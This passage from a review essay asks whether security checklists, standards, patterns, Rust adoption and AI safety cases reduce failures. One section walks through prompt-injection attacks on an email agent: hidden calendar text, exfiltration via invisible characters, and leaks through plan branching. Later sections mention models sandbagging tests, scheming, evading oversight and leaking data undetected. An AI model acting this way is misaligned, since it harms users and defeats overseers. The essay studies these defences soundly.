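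Yet cross-site scripting and SQL injection are still common. Scholte, Balzarotti and Kirda (2012), in *Have things changed now?*, found about as many reports of them in 2009 as in 2006, despite the lists that OWASP, MITRE and others had published. Most of the attacks remained simple, so developers had not eliminated even the easy cases. Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025) lists cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second. Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, describes a review by the American cybersecurity agency CISA of its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Of the catalogue's entries, 41.5% belonged to types that had been on the CWE Top 25 nearly every year since 2019.

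These findings are consistent with Veracode's. A ranking always has something in first place, even if every weakness on it is becoming rarer. The number of reports also grows as people write more software and more researchers examine it, so reports can rise while the share of applications with a given flaw falls. The rankings do show that mistakes with simple, well-known remedies persist after two decades of awareness. Wysopal thinks this is because most people work as developers for only 10 or 15 years, so there are always newcomers who have yet to learn the remedies.

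Finding a flaw doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. According to IT Brew, the average time to fix a flaw in Veracode's data rose from 171 days in 2020 to 252 in 2025. The average was slightly lower in Veracode's 2026 report, at 243 days, but the share of organisations with flaws left open for more than a year rose from 74% to 82%. The lists may have helped reduce failures, but nobody has isolated their effect.

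### Security checklists in code review

Many companies have a programmer review each change to a colleague's code before it enters the product. This review is a good time to use a security checklist, and OWASP publishes one with 78 items. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested shorter versions in an online experiment with 150 participants, 93 of them employed as software engineers. Everyone reviewed the same 160 lines of Java, which registered users for a web service and contained two planted flaws. An error message copied users' private data into a log, and the program protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

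The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group received no special instruction. Another was told that the researchers were interested in security issues and received a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups received the same instruction and a checklist, either a 22-item version of OWASP's list or a seven-item version in which every item applied to the code. Both checklists had items that pointed to the planted flaws.

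| Condition | Participants | Found the leaking error message | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction only | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% in the last cell, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

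Braz and colleagues report that participants who received the security instruction, with or without a checklist, were eight times more likely to find a flaw. This figure is an odds ratio, although it is described in the abstract as a probability. With the instruction alone, participants found 44 of the 82 flaws they could have found (54%). Without it, they found 8 of 66 (12%). The odds of finding a flaw (finds divided by misses) rose from 8/58 to 44/38, a factor of 8.4. The probability rose by a factor of 4.4, which is still a large effect for one short instruction.

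Neither checklist added a statistically significant improvement, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful one. For the weak password protection, the adjusted odds with the seven-item list were about 1.3 times the odds with the instruction alone, and the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.4 to 4.

Participants' comments help explain the result. Some had spotted the flaws before looking at the list. Others lacked the knowledge to use it, including one who had thought MD5 was a good choice. Unlike a surgical team, a reviewer has to recognise a fault that may be unfamiliar. Of the 76 participants with a checklist, 32 thought it had helped.

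Companies still have reason to use checklists. Both checklist groups did far better than the group with no instruction, so where nobody normally mentions security, a checklist could help just by raising the subject. Braz and colleagues also cite Smarjov's study of HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report vulnerabilities. In that study, the likelihood of finding a new vulnerability was 2.92 times higher when developers had not followed OWASP's checklist. But developers who complete checklists probably take more care in other ways too, which could explain some of the difference.

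In the experiment, the instruction changed reviewers' behaviour in a single review, but that doesn't show whether it would still work after a reviewer had seen it on 500 changes in a row.

### Security patterns

Supporters of security patterns often recommend them to designers who are not security experts. Koen Yskout and colleagues tested this advice in *Do security patterns really help designers?* (2015). They had 32 teams of master's students design a realistically sized banking system, some with security patterns and some without. They detected no difference in the security of the designs or the productivity of the teams, but the teams preferred having the patterns.

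The experiment had only 32 teams, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Patterns might also help experienced architects more than students, because the architects have already faced the problems that patterns describe, but then patterns would mostly help the people who need them least.

Perhaps the students had trouble finding the right pattern. An earlier experiment by Yskout and colleagues, *Does organizing security patterns focus architectural choices?* (2012), tested whether extra notes in the pattern documentation made selection easier for 90 master's students. Students with the notes had fewer alternatives to consider, but they took just as long to choose. The experiment did not compare using patterns with using none.

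*Evaluation of the Pattern-based method for Secure Development (PbSD)* (2012), from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, reported a better result. It compared a pattern-based method for designing databases with the usual approach of writing access rules directly in SQL, the standard database language. People using the pattern-based method specified more accurately who could see which tables, columns and rows, and they finished sooner.

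But the method includes much more than a written pattern. It guides the designer, checks that the design follows the organisation's access policy, and then generates the database structure. The researchers suggest that patterns in general may have similar benefits, but say this needs further study. The students' experience in 2015 is a reason to doubt this, and the checking and code generation may account for most of the gain.

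Written security patterns have therefore been adopted, at least by students who had them available and liked using them. There is no good evidence yet that they affect how secure the resulting designs are.

### Compliance standards

Standards like the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) change behaviour. Companies that handle payment cards must follow it, and breaking its rules can cost them $5,000 to $100,000 a month. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) reports that one partner organisation assigned a tenth of its workforce solely to compliance.

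Stevens and colleagues asked what could still go wrong in an organisation that followed every rule exactly. They read three standards line by line: the American tax authority's rules for protecting tax data, a security standard for the electricity grid, and PCI DSS. At least three researchers examined each document, and for the tax rules they discarded any issue they could not all agree on. They identified 148 issues across the three standards.

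The tax rules contained 81 of them. Some rules were out of date. One required staff to change their passwords regularly, which encourages people to write them down near their desks, so the standard made organisations less secure than they might have been without it. Another set out how to restore a system from a backup after an attack, but did not require anyone to check that the backup was clean. The rules also required a review after any "significant change" without defining the term or naming who should do it.

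PCI DSS concentrates on the part of a network that holds card data, so a company could pass an audit with no security controls on neighbouring systems, from which an attacker might break in.

To check their judgement, the researchers showed 49 of the 148 issues to four experts who worked with the standards. The experts confirmed 36, meaning they had seen the problem or its consequences in practice. They considered another 10 plausible and rejected three. These proportions may not hold for the other 99 issues, because the researchers gave priority to the most serious ones when choosing which to show. But the experts' jobs depended on these standards, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problems.

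New York City's experts rejected one concern because the city always encrypts whole tax records, and another because it gathers background records from everywhere a job applicant has lived or worked. The standard required neither precaution, but the city's staff knew more than the standard contained, which made the city safer than the standard alone would have.

Standards bodies could respond to such criticism by writing longer and more exact rules, but rules that fit today's systems more closely might go out of date faster. The researchers found a dozen issues in the tax rules that involved portable devices or cloud storage, where working habits had changed. They also found no clear procedure for reporting a problem in a standard, although their work led to one change in PCI DSS.

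All four experts had seen auditors use the documents as line-by-line checklists, a use the standards' creators say they never intended. Some organisations prepare for an audit and then neglect security until the next one. Auditors certified the American retailer Target as compliant with PCI DSS in September 2013, and attackers stole a vast amount of its customers' data that November.

But Stevens and colleagues did not count breaches or compare organisations with and without a standard, so a standard with 81 weaknesses may still be far better than none.

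Some evidence from Britain suggests that basic requirements prevent harm. Since 2014 the government has backed Cyber Essentials, a certificate for organisations that have five kinds of control in place: firewalls, secure settings, prompt security updates, limits on users' access, and protection against malicious software. The government's 2024 evaluation of the scheme cited insurance figures in which organisations with these controls made 92% fewer claims.

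This is evidence about failures, which Stevens and colleagues did not measure. The certificate may not have caused the difference, since careful organisations are more likely to seek one and would probably have made fewer claims anyway. A substantial effect is still plausible. CISA's review, as Zorz describes it, found that most of the compromises it studied came from opportunistic criminals scanning the internet for known flaws. Installing updates promptly stops many such attacks, though it does little against a determined spy.

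### Safe coding on Android

Memory safety is an example of a rule that a tool can enforce. A program has a memory-safety flaw if it can read or write memory that it should not touch, for example by running past the end of a list. Attackers can use such flaws to steal data or take control. The older languages C and C++ largely leave it to programmers to avoid them. A compiler translates source code into a form a computer can run, and the compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects most code that could have these flaws.

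Around 2019 Google's Android team began writing more of its new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages, but left most of the old code alone. In 2024 Google reported that memory-safety flaws had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that a year later they were below 20% for the first time.

Google says that the number of memory-safety flaws fell along with their share, apart from a slight rise in 2023, and it expected only 36 for the whole of 2024. If so, the share did not fall just because other flaws had become more common.

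It may seem odd that this worked while most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages. The reason is that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, and people gradually find and fix those in older code. Google models the decline as

D(t) = D(0) × e^(−t/L),

where D(t) is the density of vulnerabilities in code that is t years old, and L is the average time a vulnerability survives. If L is 2.5 years, as in Google's simulation, then code that is five years old has e^2, or about 7.4, times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Stopping the supply of new flaws therefore has a large effect within a few years, without the enormous expense of rewriting everything.

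Vander Stoep estimates how the rate of memory-safety vulnerabilities differs between Rust and C or C++. Google had found one potential vulnerability of this kind in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and had fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with around 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. A rate based on one flaw is uncertain, but even five flaws would leave a thousandfold difference. A more serious objection is that people have had much longer to search the C and C++ code, so the gap may narrow as the Rust code ages.

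Rust also saved the developers time, whereas security rules usually require extra work now for a benefit people may never notice. For changes of similar size, Rust code needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ and spent 25% less time in review. The team withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. However, Google's engineers may have chosen Rust for tasks that suited it, so the language may not account for the whole difference.

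Android's change was not a controlled experiment, and Google also worked to make its C and C++ code safer during the same years. Still, the fall was large, lasted for six years, and tracked the languages used for new code. Of the formats used in software security, safe coding has the strongest evidence of reaching the last level, fewer failures.

### A tool that few participants could do without

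A small experiment on encryption supports the same approach. Non-specialist programmers often use encryption libraries wrongly, for example by choosing an outdated setting. CogniCrypt, an add-on for Eclipse, a program for writing code, generates suitable code for the task the developer specifies and warns about insecure use.

*Securing Your Crypto-API Usage Through Tool Support* (Krüger, Reif and colleagues) analysed results from 24 Java developers, all graduate students. Each developer encrypted a file and set up a secure connection to a server, using CogniCrypt for one task and ordinary Eclipse for the other. With CogniCrypt, 22 of the 24 produced a program that ran, while only eight did without it. In the file task, eight of the 12 working programs made with CogniCrypt met every security criterion, compared with one of the six made without it.

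The researchers had recruited 32 students, but excluded eight who never ran CogniCrypt's code generator or its checker, even though the instructor had asked them to. The results therefore describe people who used the tool, and the benefit of giving it to a team would probably be smaller. Some students who did use it picked the wrong type of task in the menu, or generated secure code and then used their own instead. An optional tool can go unused, as a checklist can, whereas an Android developer working in Rust has to write code that the compiler accepts.

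### Does safe coding replace written guidance?

Safe coding is a form of codification in which specialists write down their knowledge for software to apply. In CogniCrypt, they use a formal language to write rules for using encryption correctly, and the software uses those rules to generate and check code. Developers no longer have to remember the rule at the right moment, which is where lists and checklists often fail.

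Building such a tool and persuading people to switch take far more work at the start than writing a page of advice, so this approach suits problems that thousands of developers share for years, such as memory safety.

People still need documents for the exceptions. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", which allow operations that the compiler can't fully check, such as controlling hardware. Android's near miss involved a flaw in unsafe Rust. A separate safeguard in Android's memory system would have stopped attackers from exploiting it, and Google responded by preparing new training on how to write and review such code. Taxonomies are also useful. CISA wants software makers to eliminate whole classes of vulnerability, and it used CWE codes to work out which classes matter most.

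The larger limit is that a tool can enforce only a rule that someone can state exactly. The rule "never read past the end of a list" applies to every program, but whether a nurse should be able to open a particular patient's record depends on the hospital, the patient and perhaps the time of day. OWASP's top-ranked risk is in this area, access control. A tool can make programmers state a permission for every record and then enforce it without fail, but it will also enforce a permission that gives the nurse too much access.

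## What have design patterns and argument templates captured for AI systems?

Most decisions about an AI system need judgement that a compiler can't supply, and design patterns and argument templates are meant to guide that judgement. An argument template lays out a safety argument with blanks for the details of one system. The best AI patterns so far are six that defend against prompt injection, because their protection follows from how the agent is built and other researchers have since examined it. Many other AI patterns are proposals that nobody has shown to work. Argument templates have made clear what evidence a developer would need, but the template for dangerous cyber capability stops applying once a model has that capability.

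### From buildings to software

The architect Christopher Alexander and his colleagues introduced the format in *A Pattern Language* (1977), a book of 253 patterns that range from the layout of regions to the depth of balconies. Under the pattern Six-Foot Balcony, every balcony should be at least six feet deep. People hardly ever use shallower ones, because a small group cannot sit comfortably around a table there. Each entry lists the larger patterns it helps to complete and the smaller ones that complete it, so a reader can work from a town down to a window. Alexander marked his confidence in each pattern with asterisks. Two meant he believed he had found something common to all good solutions, one meant partial progress, and none meant other solutions were probably possible.

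Erich Gamma, Richard Helm, Ralph Johnson and John Vlissides brought the idea to a wide audience of programmers in *Design Patterns* (1994), which describes 23 patterns. Their Observer pattern shows the usual parts:

- **Context:** A program displays the same data in several windows, such as a table and a chart.
- **Problem:** Every window has to stay in step with the data.
- **Forces:** The windows should update at once, but the code that holds the data should not depend on every window that someone may add later.
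- **Solution:** Each window registers with the data object, which notifies all registered windows when the data change.
- **Consequences:** Programmers can add windows freely, but a small change may set off a long and costly chain of updates.
- **Known uses:** Several existing toolkits for building user interfaces, including Smalltalk's, work this way.

Forces are the competing considerations that a designer has to balance. Readers can use them to judge when the pattern is unnecessary. For example, a program with a single window has no conflict to resolve.

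A design needs known uses to count as a pattern rather than just a good idea. Gamma and his co-authors included only designs that people had applied more than once in different systems, and they gave at least two examples of each from different domains. Many later pattern writers ask for three. A design that worked once may have succeeded because the team was unusually good, whereas several independent uses suggest that it can work elsewhere. They also let the writer report drawbacks that people have met in practice. Still, known uses are modest evidence, because they show that people adopted a design and kept it but don't compare it with an alternative. Yskout's experiment did make such a comparison and detected no gain in security.

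### The Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, has applied the design pattern format to AI on a large scale. Its researchers thought published ethics principles left practitioners with little more than truisms. For the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) searched academic databases and Google for material published up to July 2022. They combined search terms for AI, responsibility and solutions, taking the responsibility terms from Australia's eight AI ethics principles. After discarding items that offered only high-level principles or only algorithms, they had 205 academic items and 69 from companies, governments and other practitioners. They counted each company once, so 13 Microsoft tools became a single item.

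The researchers sorted the patterns into three groups. Governance patterns are for regulators, managers and teams, and include regulatory sandboxes and ethics committees. Process patterns apply to stages of development, and include testing whether a system meets its ethical requirements. Product patterns are features of the AI system itself. *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (Lu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with 63 patterns: 24 governance, 17 process and 22 product.

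CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher* is a typical product pattern. Its context is that AI systems should support people's autonomy, and its problem is how to let people turn the AI on and off when they need to. The solution is a control that works like a kill switch. Designers can add human approval for critical decisions, a way to undo a decision, and a guard that allows the AI to run only under preset conditions. The listed benefits are greater trust and human control. The drawbacks are that the system then depends on the quality of its non-AI parts and that frequent switching may disrupt a real-time system. The known uses are Tesla's Autopilot, which the driver can override, Waymo's cars with human safety drivers, and a Baidu minibus that a staff member can switch to manual by braking.

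All three known uses are road vehicles, so they provide little evidence about whether the switch suits a loan system or a chatbot. The entry also omits that a person who has had nothing to do for an hour may be slow to notice that it is time to take over, a drawback familiar from automated driving. Checking how the known uses had turned out would probably have revealed this.

The weakness comes from how the researchers collected the patterns. If several papers used federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay on people's own devices, they recorded "federated learner" as a pattern. They then looked for known uses in the same documents and through extra searches. The recurring patterns are therefore often proposals in the literature, and some of the known uses fit their patterns only loosely. The certification entry cites an executive course at a Canadian university, and the entry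 on diverse teams cites Google's diversity report. The catalogue covers drawbacks more frankly, noting for example that companies often carry out an ethical risk assessment only once, using subjective judgement.

Lu, Luo and their co-authors, two of whom worked at the bank Westpac and the software company Atlassian, tried the catalogue on a chatbot for financial services built with IBM's Watson Assistant. They divided the work into planning, design, implementation, testing, deployment and monitoring, listed risks at each stage, and matched patterns to them. For example, an Indigenous customer wants answers in both English and an Indigenous language. The team writes a checkable requirement that every response come with those language options, and later tests the chatbot against it. The mode switcher becomes a rule here that developers must approve any configuration suggested by machine learning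 before release.

During the exercise, the researchers found two useful techniques missing from the catalogue, cross-validation and blind testing, and added them as patterns. But they did not compare the chatbot with one designed without the catalogue, or count any failures. One pattern, risk assessment, appears at all six stages, so it gives a designer little help in choosing what to do at a particular stage. The study shows that the catalogue offers suggestions for each stage of a project, but not that they help.

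CSIRO has some evidence that its *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* is being adopted. According to *Operationalizing Responsible AI at Scale*, CSIRO's industry partners have put some of the patterns into their governance policies and development guidelines, and CSIRO teaches the catalogue in Australian graduate schools. The catalogue's website also maps the patterns to the European Union's AI Act and to ISO/IEC 42001. None of this measures how engineers behave after adoption.

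### Six patterns against prompt injection

Prompt injection, a narrower problem, has produced more testable patterns. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the view that no current language model can reliably recognise every malicious instruction. Filters and special training make attacks harder but can't rule them out. The paper therefore assumes that attacks on the model will succeed, and its patterns limit what those attacks can achieve. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. An agent restricted in this way can no longer do arbitrary tasks.

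| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Little through outside data, since the model reads none |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | Alter the content that those actions use |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer about that document wrong |
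| Dual LLM | A model with tools never reads untrusted text, and a model without tools reads it instead | Corrupt the text that the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and sends untrusted text to models without tools | Corrupt values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request from the model's view before the model writes its reply | Hide instructions in the data that the system retrieves |

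A user might ask an assistant with read and write access to their email and calendar to send today's schedule to their boss. An attacker could have sent the user a meeting invitation with hidden text that says to forward confidential messages. An ordinary assistant would read that text when it checks the calendar, and may obey it.

With plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to two steps before it opens the calendar. It will read today's calendar, then send an email to John Doe's address. The plan leaves the body of the email blank. The hidden text in the calendar can't add a step or change the address, because the plan already fixes both. But it can change the body, so the boss may receive a false schedule or a request to approve something dangerous.

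Other tasks leave more room for attack. If the user wants to notify "my regular collaborators", the assistant has to work out the recipients from the mailbox, and an attacker may influence that list. If the user asks for a reply to an attacker's email using information from recent messages, the plan has to include a search of the mailbox. Hidden text could then make the assistant search for something more sensitive and encode it in the reply in invisible characters.

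The dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, uses one model to read untrusted text and another to act. A privileged model receives the user's request and controls the tools. It asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, to process the untrusted text, for example to draft a message from a calendar. The privileged model sees only a label for the result, such as VAR, and ordinary software replaces the label with the text when the message is sent. Instructions hidden in the calendar therefore never reach the model that can act, but they do reach the quarantined model, which may write whatever the attacker wants into the draft. If the quarantined model also received confidential messages for the task, it can copy them into the draft. The draft could also carry a new injection to a colleague's AI assistant.

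Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect neither pattern to make this assistant much less useful, since the choice of actions should rarely depend on what an email says, but they did not measure this. The plan does need to be flexible enough to send a varying number of messages. The assistant could no longer handle requests such as "do whatever my landlord's email asks", because the email would have to supply the plan. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because under plan-then-execute it can no longer look at the results, decide that they don't answer the question, and try another query.

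Asking the user to confirm each email would catch many of the remaining attacks. Confirming is easy enough at a desk but much harder on a smartwatch, and even a careful reader can miss invisible characters.

### Tests and uptake of the six patterns

Later work has confirmed both the protection and its limits. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally analyzes dual-LLM agents that follow a fixed plan. In one example, an injection adds no tool call, but the quarantined model quotes private notes in a reply that the plan sends out. Tags that record each piece of data's source let a monitor block this leak, but tags that follow only the data can miss leaks through the plan's choice of path. Suppose the plan takes one path if the quarantined model answers 1 and another if it doesn't. A hijacked model can answer 1 exactly when the private notes contain a 1, so the path taken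 reveals whether they do, even though no tagged text has left the system.

CaMeL, a system from Google and ETH Zurich researchers, combines such tags with code-then-execute. *AgentSys* (2026) tested it on AgentDojo, a set of realistic agent tasks with attacks planted in them. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as an agent without defences. The developers of a rival defence ran this test, and they used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that may have struggled to write correct programs. CaMeL's own developers reported a much smaller loss in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), where CaMeL solved 77% of tasks and an undefended agent solved 84%. The size of the loss seems to depend heavily on the model and on how well engineers build the system.

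An agent can have an attack success rate of zero simply because it can hardly do anything. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a replication study's warning that testers should report whether the attacker's goal was feasible and whether the agent had the necessary action available.

Researchers and technical writers have taken up the patterns quickly. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) explains how to build plan-then-execute agents and adds controls for risks that the pattern does not address. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, lists four of the six patterns among its defences for whole systems, but calls complete prevention an open problem. These publications show that specialists know the patterns, but not how many commercial agents use them or whether those agents suffer fewer successful attacks.

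### The agent catalogues of 2026

Other researchers have tried to catalogue agent design as a whole. *Agentic Design Patterns* (Dao, Lam and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into five subsystems and derives 12 patterns for problems that arise between them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) uses a grid of seven things an agent does, such as remembering and reasoning, and six ways of arranging the work, such as a chain or a loop, and fills 28 of the 42 cells. *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (Milosevic and Rabhi, 2026) lists 46 patterns and connects them to an international standard for describing organisations and their obligations. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) offers a different set of 12 patterns for security, reliability, monitoring and cost.

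The catalogues overlap a good deal in substance and very little in vocabulary.

| Task | Dao and colleagues | Huang and Zhou | Milosevic and Rabhi | Yu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling tools | Tool Use | Tool Dispatch | Tool-Using | None |
| Planning the work | Planner | Plan-and-Execute | Hierarchical Planning | None |
| Criticising results | Reflector | Generator-Critic | Critic-Actor | None |
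| Recording actions | None | Observability Harness | Audit Trail | Action Audit Trail |
| Limiting access or damage | None | Blast Radius Control | Access Control | Tool Scope Sandbox |

Patterns are useful largely because they give engineers a shared vocabulary, but two patterns with similar names can be confused. Huang and Zhou offer Plan-and-Execute for tasks in which the order of actions depends on intermediate results. The security pattern plan-then-execute is meant to stop results from influencing the choice of actions. An engineer who confused the two could build an agent with a planner and no protection against prompt injection.

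The catalogues also disagree about what counts as a pattern. ReAct is a common method in which an agent alternates between reasoning and acting. Milosevic and Rabhi list it as pattern number one, while Dao and colleagues treat it as a flawed design that their patterns can repair. Huang and Zhou gave it a cell in their grid in March 2026 but had removed it by May, on the grounds that all the other patterns run inside the ReAct loop.

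Few of the entries meet the test that Gamma and his co-authors set. Dao and colleagues describe their framework as mainly conceptual, a way to organise existing ideas, and call measuring its benefits a critical next step. Yu labels four of his patterns as novel. One of them, Prompt Guard, scans text for known kinds of injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this sort of filter unable to give guarantees, though Yu does recommend combining it with other defences. Yu's case study measured how widely code for matters such as security was scattered across an open-source agent framework of about 129,000 lines, which supports his diagnosis of the problem better than his remedies.

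Milosevic and Rabhi write that patterns work because they embody proven practice. Yet their template has a field for references but none for known uses, and the reference for ReAct is the research paper that introduced it. Huang and Zhou coined names for 15 of their 28 patterns, but the designs themselves may not be new, and they point to working products. Their Approval Gate, which blocks some actions, allows others and sends the rest to a person, resembles the permission system in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. But their five "empirical laws" of choosing patterns come from comparing four designs that they worked out with their own framework, for tasks such as assessing loans and sorting emergency patients. Establishing a law would require measurements of competing designs.

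CSIRO's earlier *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (2024), with 18 patterns, did record known uses. Omitting them makes it easier to publish quickly in a young subject, and there is a case for naming promising designs early so that others can test them. Marking patterns with asterisks, as Alexander did, would solve much of the problem, because readers could then tell a proven solution from a proposal.

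### Arguments with blanks to fill in

Safety engineers faced a similar need for reuse in the 1990s. A safety case for a railway or an aircraft could run to hundreds of pages, and readers had trouble finding the argument among the evidence. Tim Kelly, John McDermid and others at the University of York developed goal-structuring notation, which draws the argument as a diagram. Rectangles hold goals, which are the claims to support. Parallelograms hold strategies, which explain how smaller goals together support a larger one. Circles hold the evidence, which the notation calls solutions. Other shapes record context and assumptions, and a diamond marks a goal that still lacks support.

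*Safety Case Construction and Reuse Using Patterns* (Kelly and McDermid, 1997) proposed replacing the details of a successful safety argument with placeholders and documenting the result, much as Gamma and his co-authors had documented software designs. In a common pattern, the top goal is the claim that system X is acceptably safe. The strategy is to address each identified hazard in turn, with the list of hazards as context. Each hazard then has its own goal, which states that engineers have removed the hazard or reduced its risk far enough, with tests or analyses as evidence. Readers can see at a glance from the diagram which hazards lack evidence, but not whether the list is complete, so a system could have evidence for every listed hazard and still be unsafe.

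### Arguing that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack

Goemans and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI*, wrote such an argument for an AI model's ability to help with cyberattacks. They used a related notation called claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim is that the model does not have capabilities that pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The template breaks it down in steps:

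1. The developer identifies the risk models, which describe who might attack, how, and what they might attack. One might be an unskilled criminal who uses the model to break into a power company.
2. For each risk model, the developer chooses proxy tasks that are easier to test than the real attack but that an attacker would need to manage. Breaking into a small practice network could be one.
3. The developer sets the conditions for each test, such as whether the model works alone or helps a person, and what tools it has.
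4. The results show that the model falls short on the tasks.

The reasoning is that if a model can't do a task, it can't carry out an attack that requires that task. Each part of this argument is open to challenge. The list of risk models may have a gap. An attacker may find a route that avoids the proxy task. The testers may have missed an ability that others will find later because they used poor prompts or tools, or the model may have performed badly on purpose. Small doubts also add up. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the four steps, and the doubts are independent, their confidence that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

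Setting out these steps is useful even when the argument fails, because a critic can say which step is wrong. Before the template, a developer might publish test scores and leave readers to guess why the scores meant the model was safe.

Once the model passes the proxy tasks, the developer can no longer use them to argue that it couldn't carry out the real attack, and more tests of the same kind won't restore that argument. Passing doesn't prove that the model could carry out the attack, since the tasks are easier. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, describes what a developer could argue next. It might claim that safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access prevent harm, or that the model behaves well even though it could do damage. The old risk models are still useful because they describe what the safeguards have to stop, but the developer now has to test whether determined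 people can get round those safeguards, rather than what the model can do. Leading developers have already had to make this change. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with the safeguards it reserves for models with high cyber capability.

The inability argument has held up longer for other dangers. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) applied it to scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. They reasoned that a model would need to understand its situation and evade oversight to scheme, so they built 16 tests of those abilities. The models they tested did not show worrying levels of either ability.

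Other templates assume that the model has the dangerous ability. Two papers give worked examples. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) considers a hypothetical agent working inside an AI company and argues that it could not leak sensitive data without being caught. The evidence comes from an exercise in which one team tries to make a model leak data undetected while another team defends. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much effort attackers need to get past a model's safeguards and, from that, the remaining risk.

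Anthropic came closer to real use in 2025 with a pilot report on the risk that its deployed model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible, and the evaluation group METR reviewed the report. Because Anthropic both wrote the argument and made the decision to deploy, METR could criticise the argument but could not block the release.

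### Nimrod and the charge of paperwork

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in September 2006 is a grave warning about safety cases. The Nimrod, a large reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably escaped and touched a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence that was meant to find hazards of this kind.

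Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The case rated the fire hazard in the relevant part of the aircraft as improbable. The outside adviser, QinetiQ, failed to check the work properly before supporting it. According to Haddon-Cave, nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and the safety case became an exercise in documenting that belief. He also criticized safety cases more widely for being too long, being outsourced to people who did not operate the equipment, and going unused once complete.

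Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She recommends that they try to show it is unsafe instead. Templates could make this bias worse, since they supply a finished argument and leave the writer only to find evidence for each part.

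Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod shows what happens when people do them badly. The open hazards were in the documents, so a reader with enough time and authority could have found them and rejected the case. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but call them "risk cases", make them short, and have the people who run the equipment write them. Before the inquiry reported, Kelly's *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008) had described several of the same faults, including cases written to excuse a finished design and cases that nobody opened after approval.

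This reply is fair to the method, but it makes the result depend heavily on who reviews the safety case and whether they can reject it. Having a separate team attack the argument can also partly answer Leveson's objection, and the control templates for AI already include such attacks on the model itself. Neither side has a controlled comparison of accident rates with and without safety cases.

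## Do checklists help the people who build and study AI?

Completing a checklist takes far less work than writing a safety case, which helps explain why AI researchers have produced so many. They use the word for a form for checking a research paper, a guide for checking a product, and a list of what a whole organisation must achieve. A checklist for tests of AI agents has produced the strongest results, exposing errors large enough to make published scores misleading. Conference checklists may have improved what authors disclose, but a separate policy on sharing code probably contributed more. There is no good evidence yet that fairness checklists or lists of company goals have made AI systems safer.

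### The reproducibility checklist

Machine-learning researchers often fail to repeat one another's experiments because papers leave out details such as the exact settings. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cites an attempt to reproduce the results of 255 papers. It succeeded for 85% of papers when the original authors helped and for 4% when they did not reply. The gap suggests that much of the know-how was missing from the papers, as with Collins's laser, although authors who trusted their results may also have been more willing to help.

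In 2019 NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, required authors to complete a checklist when they submitted a paper and again with the final version. They answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to items such as whether the paper clearly defined its error bars, which show how much a result varies. The conference also began to expect, but not require, code with accepted papers that presented a new algorithm.

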